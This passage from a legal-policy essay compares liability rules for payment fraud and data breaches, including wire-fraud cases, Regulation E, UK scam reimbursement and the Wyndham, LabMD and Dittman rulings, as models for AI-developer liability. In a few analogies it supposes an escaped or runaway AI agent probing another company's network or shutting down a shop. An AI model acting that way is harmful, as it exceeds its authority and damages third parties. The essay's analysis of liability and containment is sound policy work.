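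No one disputed that Comerica's employees had acted honestly, so the question was whether they had followed reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Experi-Metal's expert testified that banks should have been using software to score and screen transactions for fraud. Judge Duggan was not persuaded that this was standard practice for commercial accounts in January 2009, because the expert named only a few banks that did it and could not say when they had started. He also found Comerica's expert unqualified to say what the standard was, because that expert had little experience with online banking or phishing.

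Duggan found neither side's evidence convincing and held that "where the burden falls is dispositive". Article 4A puts the burden of proving good faith on the bank, so Comerica lost. Duggan added that he was inclined to think a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have stopped the wires sooner, given their number, their destinations and the $5 million overdraft.

*Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank* shows how much the burden of proof matters when an industry has no settled practice. If Experi-Metal had been required to prove what a fair bank would do, it would have had to absorb the loss on the same evidence. Anyone drafting a safe harbor for AI developers must also decide which side bears the burden, and AI development has even less settled practice for either side to prove.

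In American Banker's *Judge Rules Against Bank in Business Phishing Case*, a Comerica spokeswoman said that the bank's security, including the token, met the regulators' guidelines and that she expected an appeals court to reverse the decision. But Duggan had already approved the security procedure, and the bank lost because of what happened after the thief passed it.

A later ruling and the 2022 comments on good faith make it harder for a customer to win a similar case. In *Choice Escrow*, the Eighth Circuit declined to apply the test of fair dealing that Duggan had drawn on, which came from a Maine case about a different part of commercial law. It did so partly because critics thought the test confused unfairness with carelessness. The court mentioned the $5 million overdraft as the kind of fact missing from the case before it. Under the 2022 comments, a bank in Comerica's position could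 defend the early wires more easily than those it processed after J.P. Morgan's call.

### Safeguards the customer never agreed to

A newer ruling from the same federal district is even more favorable to banks. *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026), in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*, summarizes the Hegira Health case. In May 2025 an impostor posing as a fraud-prevention officer at Fifth Third Bank obtained Hegira's login credentials and administrative access to its accounts. Someone then changed the settings so that a wire needed approval from only one user instead of two. The bank processed 14 wires, totaling about $2.09 million, to recipients who all shared one Miami address. Hegira recovered some of the money and sued for the rest.

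Hegira argued that Fifth Third's fraud engine, risk scoring, alerts and holds should have caught the transfers. Judge Susan DeClercq dismissed the suit on July 30, 2026. Hegira had not claimed that it and the bank had agreed to use these measures, so the bank's failure to use them could not support a claim under Article 4A. DeClercq decided the case on the complaint alone, so she heard no evidence on whether the bank's procedure was good.

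The reasoning, as the magazine summarizes it, is open to question. A bank without an agreed security procedure normally owes a refund for unauthorized wires, so a customer that alleged such wires and demanded its money back might have had a better claim than one that listed the tools the bank had failed to use.

*Patco* and *Hegira* also treat similar technology differently. Ocean Bank's risk scores were part of the system it asked the court to approve, and its failure to act on them helped make that system unreasonable. Fifth Third's fraud engine was legally irrelevant because Hegira did not allege any agreement to use it. Together, the rulings give banks a reason to leave their best fraud detection out of customer agreements, even if they use it every day. The facts in *Hegira* also show that dual control, the safeguard that decided *Choice Escrow*, offers little protection if a thief with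 administrative access can switch it off.

### When only actual knowledge counts

The commercial reasonableness standard does not apply to every bank that handles a fraudulent payment. In October 2018, hackers who had broken into the email of Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in New York State, posed as its supplier, Olympic Steel. They asked Studco to send future payments to a new account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia, and Studco's staff ordered four payments totaling $558,868.71. Because Studco had authorized the payments, its own bank's security procedure was not at issue, and Studco sued the credit union that received the money.

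The new account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer of 1st Advantage. She had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a real estate business. Studco's payment orders named Olympic Steel but gave Taylor's account number. The credit union's software detected the mismatch each time and stored a warning. It produced hundreds to thousands of warnings a day, some for differences as small as a missing initial, and nobody routinely read them.

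A federal trial judge awarded Studco the full amount because the credit union had no reasonable routine for passing on important information. The Fourth Circuit reversed in March 2025 in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (FindLaw), applying section 4A-207. Under that section, the recipient's bank may rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number refer to different people, and it "need not determine" whether they match. Judge Niemeyer held that "know" means actual knowledge by an individual at the bank, not knowledge the bank would have had if it had been careful. The credit union therefore had no duty to set up a routine for checking names.

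Niemeyer's main argument was about speed and cost. The automated clearing house network processes more than 33 billion transfers a year, and he thought it would come to a standstill if people had to review every trivial difference in a name. He also put the loss on Studco because it had dealt with the thieves. Studco had missed several signs of fraud, such as an email address ending in "Olysteel.net" when its supplier used "Olysteel.com". 1st Advantage's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) added that Studco never phoned Olympic to confirm the change, and that an Ohio steel company could not legally have been a member of a local credit union in Virginia. The membership problem should perhaps have made Studco suspicious, but it would also have given anyone at the credit union who had read the warning good reason for suspicion.

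Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with the finding that there was no evidence the credit union knew the name and account number didn't match. On October 25, after the first payments had arrived, Taylor's two attempts to wire money overseas triggered a sanctions alert. The credit union canceled them, and its compliance manager began looking into her account. It then accepted two more payments from Studco, worth over $150,000. Wynn thought a court could infer that an employee had seen the name warnings by then. He still ruled against Studco because, in his view, a sender can recover only from its own bank, which must then pursue the next bank in the chain.

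Studco asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing in its *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2025) that two rulings by another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, allow a bank to be treated as knowing what due diligence would have revealed. The brief also counted at least twelve suspicious in-person encounters and 33 reviews of Taylor's account, which the Fourth Circuit never sent back for the trial judge to weigh under the stricter test. The conflict between the courts is narrower than Studco suggested, because the customers in both Eleventh Circuit cases lost. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025) reports that the justices refused the case without comment on October 6, 2025. The refusal leaves the Fourth Circuit's ruling in force but does not endorse it.

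The law firm Katten titled its note on the decision *The More You Know Can Hurt You*. Under an actual-knowledge test, a bank that assigns someone to read the warnings can become liable for the ones that person sees, and it can avoid that liability by leaving them unread. Banks have other reasons to look for fraud, including their duties to detect money laundering. But section 4A-207 itself gives them no reason to build a better filter to separate the few warnings worth reading from the many harmless name mismatches.

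Ocean Bank and 1st Advantage both had software that flagged the fraud, but neither read the output. This counted against Ocean Bank because a judge was assessing the quality of its procedure. 1st Advantage, a credit union, lacked the knowledge required for liability because it had not read the alerts. The choice between these rules would also matter for a developer whose monitoring software flags an AI agent probing another company's network. If the developer were liable only for what its staff actually knew, it could reduce its legal risk by not reading the alerts.

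## Payment rules that leave the loss with the firm

Under Article 4A, who bears the loss depends on how good the bank's security procedure was. Some other payment rules leave the loss with a firm however good its security was, or assign it based only on whether the firm had adopted one particular technology. Fraud figures exist for a few of these rules, but they seldom isolate a rule's effect because other things changed at the same time.

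### Capped losses for consumers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover debit cards, cash machines and most other electronic payments from consumer accounts. A consumer who reports an unauthorized transfer within two business days of discovering it loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, but only if a prompt report would have prevented the extra loss. After 60 days, the consumer has no protection against losses that an earlier report would have prevented. The bank bears the burden of proof.

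Suppose a thief gets a customer's online banking password and takes $20,000 from her account through a transfer the Act covers. If she tells the bank the next day, she loses $50 and the bank loses $19,950. The bank cannot reduce its share by showing that its security was excellent or that she was careless with the password. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, recounts that a national commission had recommended making consumers pay for specified types of negligence. Congress instead based liability on how quickly consumers report. On Judge Oetken's reading, legislators worried that consumers would not understand the new technology and thought banks were better placed to bear the risk.

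Congress passed the Act soon after the systems it governs appeared, so there is little earlier fraud to compare with. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the first version of Regulation E in 1979, acknowledged that it had little data and that the long-run effects "will have to be measured historically".

### Cash-machine disputes in the US and Britain

*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 paper by the Cambridge University security researcher Ross Anderson, compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash-machine withdrawal. American banks generally had to refund the money unless they could show that the customer was wrong. In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), a New York City court accepted a customer's word over the bank's computer records in a dispute about $800 of withdrawals. British banks tended to insist that their systems could not be at fault, which in practice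 left customers to prove otherwise.

In one of Anderson's examples, a bank clerk issued an extra card on the account of a customer in Hastings, England, and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the customer when she complained, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed. Most of the frauds Anderson collected had similarly ordinary causes, such as dishonest staff and sloppy procedures, and few involved code-breaking.

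In a 2001 essay, Anderson wrote that American banks suffered much less cash-machine fraud than European banks even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. British banks, he wrote, had grown careless because customers usually bore the loss.

The evidence for this is thin by modern standards. Anderson compared a handful of countries whose banks, courts and criminals differed in many ways, and British banks published little about their losses, so his cases cannot show how much fraud the American rule prevented. They are more convincing on the narrower claim that a bank that can dismiss complaints may fail to discover faults in its own systems.

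### Whether the cap reaches online wires

The Act excludes transfers that a bank makes for a consumer through Fedwire or another service used mainly by banks and businesses. For decades courts and regulators took this to mean that Article 4A governed every step of a consumer wire. In January 2024, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, challenged that view by suing Citibank over thefts from customers' accounts.

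The complaint describes ten customers who lost money when scammers got into their online accounts and sent wires. According to the complaint, Citibank told customers to visit a branch and sign a notarized affidavit before it would investigate, then often used details from the affidavit to deny their claims. James alleged that complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about Citibank's handling of wire fraud nearly tripled between 2020 and 2022. Citibank replied that the Act did not cover wires, and told Insurance Journal (2025) that its "industry-standard practices" had long satisfied the law. Following industry standards could help Citibank under Article 4A, but it is no defense to a claim for reimbursement under the Act.

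On January 21, 2025, Oetken let the main claims proceed. He accepted James's argument that a consumer wire has three separate steps: the customer's bank debits her account, the banks move money between themselves, and the recipient's bank credits the recipient. In his view the exclusion covers only the step between banks, so the Act still protects the customer against a fraudulent debit.

Oetken's reasoning depended largely on the word "transfer". The exclusion first uses the word without defining it, then mentions a service that "transfers" funds held at banks. The second use can only mean movement between banks, because consumers have no direct access to Fedwire. Oetken thought the word should have the same meaning both times. Citibank wanted "transfer" to mean the entire wire, but Oetken asked where such a wire begins. If one roommate gives another cash to wire to their landlord, few people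 would call the cash part of the wire transfer.

Citibank objected that Oetken's reading makes the exclusion unnecessary, because a payment between two banks never touches a consumer's account and so was never covered. Oetken replied that Congress may have had in mind a customer who walked into a branch in 1978 and asked for a wire. The request would not be an electronic transfer, but the bank's later message might be, and Congress could have wanted to keep it outside the Act. He added that legislators sometimes include unnecessary words to be safe. Citibank probably has the better argument here, since Oetken's example requires Congress to have worried about a fairly unlikely reading of its own definition. Oetken's strongest point is that the exclusion covers transfers "made by a financial institution", and a thief who logs in and orders a payment is not a financial institution.

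He also held that the Act can cover transfers between a customer's own accounts when a thief moves savings into checking to steal them all at once. Citibank argued that the customer receives a benefit because that step causes no loss. Oetken disagreed because the transfer makes the money easier to steal.

James also lost her claim that Citibank had failed to describe its security protocols in understandable language. Oetken ruled that the bank had no duty to disclose them, partly because its terms did not commit it to any protocol beyond a username and password. The same terms could hurt Citibank if Article 4A governs after all, because only security checks that the bank and customer agreed on count under that article.

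The CFPB supported New York in a 2024 statement of interest but moved to withdraw it after the ruling. The *Motion to Withdraw Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Statement of Interest* (2025) called the statement inappropriate because it could impose significant liability on banks without fair notice. The CFPB took no position in the motion on who was right.

In April 2025 Oetken, in *Memorandum and Order*, let Citibank seek an immediate appeal and paused the case. He did not think the bank was likely to win, but he considered the question difficult and important. He also explained that the evidence at trial would center on Citibank's security protocols if Article 4A applied, and on whether the customer had authorized each transfer and whether the bank had reimbursed her if the Act applied. Citibank promised interim measures to limit the harm to defrauded customers during the appeal.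 The Second Circuit agreed on September 17, 2025 to hear the appeal, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025).

Other courts are split. Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* reports that a federal court in South Carolina adopted Oetken's reasoning and one in Colorado followed him on transfers between a customer's own accounts. A California court refused to follow him in March 2026, reasoning that Congress would not have needed to extend parts of the Act to consumers' remittances abroad in 2010 if the Act already covered consumer wires. Two federal appeals courts had earlier treated wires as excluded, but neither considered New York's theory, and in one case the customer had ordered the wire in person at a branch.

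The Second Circuit heard argument on April 6, 2026. The judges seemed responsive to Citibank's position, according to Perera (2026), in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*. The court had not ruled as of May 4, and Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in the year (*Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026).

The American Bankers Association and other trade groups predicted that applying the Act to online consumer wires would lead to transfer limits, higher fees or an end to the service, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025). Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) adds that banks built many of their procedures around Article 4A and might have to rethink them. These forecasts come from the industry that would pay for the losses.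 Debit cards have remained available for more than four decades under the Act's caps, but the comparison is limited because wires are typically larger and harder to reverse.

### Customers tricked into paying

Even a victory for New York would not help most people whom scammers persuade to send money themselves, because the Act protects consumers against transfers that someone else initiates without authority. Article 4A does not help them either, because a tricked customer has still authorized the order.

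*Harborview Capital Partners, LLC v. Cross River Bank*, a federal court decision in New Jersey, illustrates the rule for businesses. A fraudster broke into the email account of Harborview's chief executive and told the company's account manager to wire money to Hong Kong. The manager sent the bank four orders totaling $1.4 million, and the bank confirmed each one with her. Harborview argued that the bank knew the company did no international business and should have investigated when the first wire failed.

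The court dismissed the suit without examining the bank's security because Harborview's own representative had sent, signed and confirmed the orders, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains. It also held that Article 4A displaced Harborview's common-law claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, which recommends the decision to banks' lawyers, praises the court for separating authorization from the quality of the bank's security. That follows the statute closely, but it means the quality of a bank's security doesn't affect the result whenever a thief deceives an employee who is authorized to order payments.

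Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports a similar outcome from June 2026, when a federal judge in New York dismissed a man's suit accusing Citibank of ignoring red flags. He had lost nearly $4 million from family trusts in a social media romance scam.

Elsewhere, judges have let two suits over scam losses proceed, though neither decision establishes that a bank must pay. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC customer who lost $390,000 to a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC argued that it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge let the suit go forward. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that in the same month a New York judge refused to dismiss James's suit, which accuses the operator of Zelle, a payment network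 run for US banks, of enabling more than $1 billion in scams.

### Mandatory reimbursement in the UK

Britain addressed the same problem with regulation. Since October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities tricked into sending money through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. The sending firm normally has five business days to repay the victim and can then recover half from the firm that received the money.

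For example, if a consumer sends £20,000 to a fake investment company, her bank repays her and collects £10,000 from the scammer's bank. The scammer's bank therefore has a reason to check who opens accounts with it. In *Studco*, by contrast, the credit union that held the fraudster's account paid nothing because nobody there had read the warnings.

The regulator capped reimbursement at £85,000 per claim, far below the £415,000 it first planned. The sending firm may also deduct up to £100. Firms need not pay if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning with a very significant degree of carelessness. They cannot use the negligence exception or the deduction against a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule excludes payments abroad, private disputes over goods or services, and claims made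 more than 13 months after the last payment. Harborview would have struggled to recover its money because its wires went to Hong Kong and were worth many times the cap.

The clearest effect has been on repayment. In 2023, victims recovered about 62 percent of the money lost to these scams, according to the trade body UK Finance. The regulator reported that in the first three months of the new rule, firms returned 86 percent of the money lost in claims the rule covered. The percentages are not directly comparable because the second leaves out excluded payments, but an increase was expected once repayment became compulsory.

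The rule's effect on fraud itself is much less clear. UK Finance recorded losses of £459.7 million in 2023 and £450.7 million in 2024, while the number of cases fell by about a fifth, from 232,429 to 185,733. The rule took effect after most of 2024 had passed, so it cannot have caused much of that fall, although firms may have strengthened their checks in anticipation. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the rule, losses were £257.5 million, 12 percent higher than a year earlier.

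The increase does not prove some banks' prediction that reimbursement would make customers careless. Scammers may have moved to larger investment frauds, and a few big cases can change the total. Many large banks had also been reimbursing victims under a voluntary code since 2019, so the compulsory rule changed less for them than it might appear to. A better test would compare firms that had signed the code with firms that had not, before and after October 2024.

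### The chip-card liability shift

The American card networks took a narrower approach. When a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card and used it in a store, the bank that had issued the real card generally bore the loss. From October 1, 2015, contract rules set by Visa, Mastercard and other networks moved the loss to the merchant's side if the customer's card had a chip but the merchant could not read it. If both sides had chip technology, or neither did, the issuer usually still paid. Cardholders kept their existing protection. Gas stations had until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps.

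The networks chose this condition because chips make copied card data far less useful in stores. A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can reuse it, while a chip produces a new code for each purchase.

Visa reported that the value of counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Chips very probably caused most of the decline, since they directly block this method of fraud. The figure doesn't show how many merchants would have bought the terminals without the liability shift, though the deadline gave them an obvious reason to buy. It also excludes merchants that had not upgraded, where criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes.

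Fraud also moved online, where the chip isn't used because the buyer types in the card's details. A Federal Reserve study published in 2018 estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, which includes online and telephone sales, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. The combined total rose by roughly $0.4 billion.

Chip cards probably caused part of the increase in remote fraud, since remote fraud also rose in Britain after chip cards were introduced there in the mid-2000s. But online shopping was growing anyway, and large data breaches had put many card numbers into criminals' hands. One year of US data is not enough to separate the fraud that chips pushed online from the fraud that would have happened there regardless.

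## "Reasonable security" in data-breach cases

A bank and its customer can agree in advance on how the bank will check payment orders. People whose records are held by a hotel chain, an employer or a laboratory almost never make such an agreement. When hackers steal the records, US courts and regulators usually apply an open standard of "reasonable" security and decide after the theft what it required of the company. The victims of an escaped AI agent would be in a similar position.

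### Fair notice in *Wyndham*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has brought cases over weak data security since 2005. It relies on a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Congress deliberately did not list which practices the ban covers. The best-known challenge to this approach is *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a hotel company's appeal to the Third Circuit.

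Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and ran the network that linked their computers to its data center. At one hotel, the user ID and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that made the software. According to the FTC, hackers got into one hotel's network in April 2008, guessed passwords until they had an administrator's account, and took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts. Hackers broke in again in March 2009, and Wyndham noticed only two months later, when customers complained of fraudulent charges. There was a third attack late that year. The FTC said the attacks affected more than 619,000 consumers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

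Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of which security practices the law required. When an agency punishes a company under the agency's own interpretation of a law, the company can sometimes insist on knowing that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". But Wyndham had argued seven times during the case that the FTC had never issued an interpretation that deserved the court's deference. Judge Ambro accepted that position and reasoned that if the court had to interpret the statute itself, Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant, a standard that is easy to meet for a civil law on business conduct.

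Under the statute, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Ambro read this as a cost-benefit analysis in which a court weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers, much as in the Hand formula. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find that its conduct fails this test. Ambro acknowledged that there would be borderline cases, but held that companies have no right to a rule precise enough to "eliminate all close calls".

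Wyndham's case was not close. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls, rather than weak ones, at critical points in its network, that some customer files were not encrypted, and that some users had never had to change default passwords. After the second attack, Ambro wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could rule against the company. The decision is therefore less useful to a company with ordinary defenses that suffers one breach. No court ever decided whether Wyndham's security was in fact unreasonable. The company settled in December 2015, accepting 20 years of obligations that included annual audits against the payment card industry's security standard.

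### The unenforceable order in *LabMD*

LabMD tested tissue samples for cancer. Around 2005 someone, presumably its billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file containing personal data on 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers, as Tjoflat (2018) recounts for the Eleventh Circuit in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that it had seen other people searching for and downloading the file. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive a copy of the file.

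The FTC's in-house judge dismissed the case against LabMD because the agency had not shown that consumers suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. The commissioners reversed the decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had already closed, to set up a reasonable security program. The order was to last at least 20 years.

The Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice but still threw out the FTC's order. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the order contained no prohibitions and instead required LabMD to rebuild its security program to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A company that violates an FTC order faces penalties, so a judge has to be able to tell whether it has complied. If the FTC later complained that LabMD had not installed a particular tool, each side would bring an expert, and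 nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, explains the court's concern that trial judges would have to decide for themselves what the order required.

*LabMD* is compatible with *Wyndham* because *LabMD* concerned an order governing future conduct, while *Wyndham* concerned liability for past conduct. A court can judge past conduct by a general standard, as juries do in negligence trials, but it cannot easily punish a company for disobeying an order that doesn't specify what to do. The title of Luib's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific in its Data-Security Orders* states the practical lesson. A regulator that wanted to control how an AI developer tests its agents would probably have to name the precautions, such as cutting off internet access during certain tests, because an order to use "reasonable containment" would have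 the same defect as the order in *LabMD*.

### The duty to protect data in *Dittman*

Victims who want compensation usually sue for negligence, and they must first show that the company owed them a duty. *Dittman v. UPMC* arose after thieves stole the names, Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, and used some of the data to file fraudulent tax returns. In November 2018, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that an employer that stores such data on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) describes the decision as the first formal recognition of this duty by a state supreme court.

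The lower courts had dismissed the case. The trial judge predicted "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" and pointed out that there was no generally accepted standard of care for data, and he doubted that expert witnesses and juries could create one. The intermediate appeals court thought it pointless to make employers pay for better security when nobody can prevent breaches altogether. A dissenting judge replied that a duty can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every harm.

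The state supreme court avoided most of this policy debate by applying an existing duty to new facts. Anyone whose actions create a risk for others must take reasonable care, and UPMC had acted by requiring its employees to hand over the data and then storing it, allegedly without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. UPMC argued that it had only possessed the data and that criminals had created the danger. The court answered that a company can be liable for someone else's crime if it should have realized that its own carelessness made the crime likely. An AI developer that gives an agent tools and a task has acted more clearly than UPMC did.

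UPMC's other defense was the economic-loss rule, which commonly bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. The Pennsylvania court held that the source of the duty matters more than the type of loss. A victim must sue under the contract if the duty comes only from a contract between the parties, but can recover purely financial losses in negligence if the duty exists independently of any contract. On that reasoning, if a runaway AI agent shut down an online shop for a week, the shop might recover its lost sales.

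The court did not extend liability to everyone who loses money. It distinguished an earlier case in which factory workers could not recover wages lost after a train derailment damaged their plant, because the railroad knew nothing of their contracts with their employer. On that reasoning, the shop's staff would probably recover nothing for lost shifts. Business groups supporting UPMC also argued that most states apply the rule broadly, so the shop's own claim might fail elsewhere.

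Georgia's supreme court took the opposite view of duty six months later. According to SecurityWeek, an employee of the state's Department of Labor had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the personal details of 4,457 benefit applicants to about 1,000 people. One applicant, Thomas McConnell, sued, relying on a general duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the court found no duty to safeguard the applicants' information. Pennsylvania had used nearly the same principle to find a duty. The facts differed, since McConnell's case involved an employee's mistake and *Dittman* involved a theft from allegedly insecure computers, but the courts still disagreed about the principle. An Illinois appeals court had also refused to recognize the duty in 2010. WLF (2019), a legal group that often supports business defendants, thought *Dittman* might influence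 other states or remain an outlier.

### Proving harm

Even where the duty exists, a victim whose data has been stolen but not yet misused may have trouble showing any damage. In 2016 a hacker stole the records of at least 200,000 patients from a Georgia clinic and demanded a ransom. The clinic refused to pay, and the hacker offered some of the data for sale. The patients sued for the cost of credit monitoring, but a lower court dismissed their claim because they were only guarding against future harm.

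Georgia's supreme court reversed that ruling in *Collins et al. v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic, P.A.* (Peterson, 2019). The patients alleged an "imminent and substantial" risk of identity theft, and a judge must accept such allegations as true at the start of a case. The court also found the allegation plausible, since people who buy stolen identities generally intend to use them. The lower court had relied on a case in which a bank put a man's Social Security number in a court filing, but nothing in that case suggested that a criminal had seen the number.

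Peterson noted that a thief's involvement makes the injury easier to show, but may make it harder for the patients to prove that the clinic breached a duty or caused the harm. If someone opens a credit card in a patient's name, for example, the clinic can argue that the details came from a different breach. Peterson left the question of duty, on which McConnell had already lost, for later.

Federal courts also require standing, meaning that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists but had sent the false reports of only 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Supreme Court held that the others could not sue for damages. Applying this rule to stolen data, the Fourth Circuit ruled in 2025 that customers of Elephant Insurance had standing if their driver's license numbers had appeared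 on the dark web, but not if hackers had merely taken the numbers. Whether a customer can sue in federal court can therefore depend on what the thief did with the data, even though the company's security was the same for every customer.

California dealt with the problem by setting damages in advance. According to JD Supra, the state's privacy law lets consumers claim $100 to $750 each per incident, even if they suffered no injury. A breach affecting 200,000 Californians could cost a company between $20 million and $150 million if its security was not reasonable.

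Companies have a strong incentive to settle any suit that survives these early objections, because the stakes are high and there is little guidance on what "reasonable" means. UPMC settled in 2021 for $2.65 million, about $43 for each person in the breach before lawyers' fees. The FTC's cases have mostly ended in settlement too. As a result, courts have written much more about who may sue than about which security is good enough.

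### The Sedona Conference's formula

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), by a working group of a nonprofit legal institute, tries to supply a test for reasonable security and describes how hard it has been for plaintiffs to find a benchmark. In *Silverpop* (2016), a company lost its negligence claim against a service provider that hackers had breached, because it produced no evidence of the usual standard in the provider's industry. In *Experi-Metal*, similarly thin evidence of industry practice hurt the bank instead, because the bank had the burden of proof.

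Other plaintiffs have borrowed the FTC's unfairness standard to define the care that companies owe them. Federal judges in Georgia allowed this in suits against the credit bureau Equifax and the restaurant chain Arby's, but the Eighth Circuit rejected it because Congress gave only the FTC the power to enforce the FTC Act. The borrowing is also somewhat circular, because Tjoflat wrote in *LabMD* that a practice is unfair only if it violates an established legal standard, such as common-law negligence.

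The Sedona Conference's proposal is a version of the Hand formula that compares two levels of security. A company's security is unreasonable if

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂.

B and P are Hand's burden and probability, and H, the size of the harm, replaces his L. Subscript 1 refers to the controls the company had, and subscript 2 to the better controls the plaintiff says it should have had. The left side is the extra burden, and the right side is the reduction in expected harm.

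In one of the group's invented examples, a start-up with 22 employees holds mortgage records on about 20 million borrowers. A routine test finds a flaw in its software, and the company schedules the repair for its next overhaul, months away. A hacker exploits the flaw before then. An expert estimates a 12.2 percent chance of harmful misuse during the delay, against 1.7 percent with an immediate repair, and $740,000 in harm if misuse occurs. Repairing at once would therefore have reduced the expected harm from $90,280 to $12,580, a difference of $77,700.

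The repair costs $5,000, but an emergency fix might have taken the service down. The start-up estimates a 59 percent chance of a two-day outage at $35,000 a day, which adds an expected cost of $41,300. The total burden is $46,300, less than the $77,700 benefit, so the delay was unreasonable. If the harm had been less than about $441,000, the same delay would have been reasonable. The expert's harm estimate is based on out-of-pocket expenses and comes to less than four cents per borrower. A higher estimate would strengthen the case against the start-up, but the result depends heavily on what the expert counts as harm.

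In the group's second, more troubling example, a medical laboratory keeps one billing computer less secure than the others because its largest client's software won't run otherwise. Securing it would cost $1,000 and lose the laboratory $1.8 million a year in profit from that client. Hackers get in through the computer and steal records on 2.5 million patients. State attorneys general and the laboratory agree that the harm was $10 million but disagree about how much safer the computer would have been if secured.

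| | Attorneys general | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a harmful breach, computer unsecured | 29.2% | 13.2% |
| Annual chance, computer secured | 1% | 10.5% |
| Expected harm avoided in the first year | $2,820,000 | $270,000 |
| Extra burden in the first year | $1,801,000 | $1,801,000 |
| Security | Unreasonable | Reasonable |

The result depends on whether securing the computer would have cut the annual risk by more than about 18 percentage points. Breach statistics can help an expert estimate that reduction, although the two sides' estimates here still differ tenfold.

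Counting the whole $1.8 million as a burden is also questionable, because it makes a risky practice easier to defend the more profitable it is. The formula covers burdens on other people as well as on the company, and the attorneys general point out that competitors offered equally good tests. If the client had moved to one of them, much of the laboratory's lost profit would have become a competitor's gain.

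The Sedona Conference also sets out how a court should treat other evidence:

- If a company ignored an industry custom that required a particular control, it must justify the omission. If it followed the custom, that counts in its favor but carries less weight, for the reason Hand gave in *Hooper*.
- A company that broke a law requiring a specific control is presumed unreasonable, but where the law allows, it can rebut the presumption with the formula.
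- The court should consider only risks that the company knew or could reasonably have known about at the time, which in most cases means the time of the breach.
- A well-designed control does not protect a company that operated it badly, just as Ocean Bank got no credit for risk scores that nobody read.

Unlike Article 4A, the formula gives no weight to what the victim agreed to and counts harm to everyone the breach might affect, so it suits cases with third parties. But a company can't tell from the formula beforehand which figures a court will accept.

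### What companies could learn in advance

In 2007, before the attacks on Wyndham, the FTC published a guidebook with a checklist for a sound security plan. It recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt investigation of incidents, advised companies to consider encryption, and warned that hackers try default passwords first. By then the FTC had also published four or five complaints about unfair security practices, at least one of which closely resembled the later case against Wyndham. The Third Circuit thought these materials could have helped the company see the danger. However, it agreed with Wyndham that the settlements themselves were "of little use" for learning what the law required, because they admitted no liability and dealt with future conduct. The court also said it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read the complaints or settlements. The FTC's lawyer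 answered only that a careful general counsel would have done so.

A company that read everything would have learned to avoid the worst mistakes, such as leaving default passwords in place or failing to look for malware from an earlier attack. It would not have learned how much more it had to do, because the guidebook did not describe any particular practice as required. Following official advice did not guarantee protection from liability, which is partly why some state legislatures later created legal defenses for companies that adopt recognized security programs.

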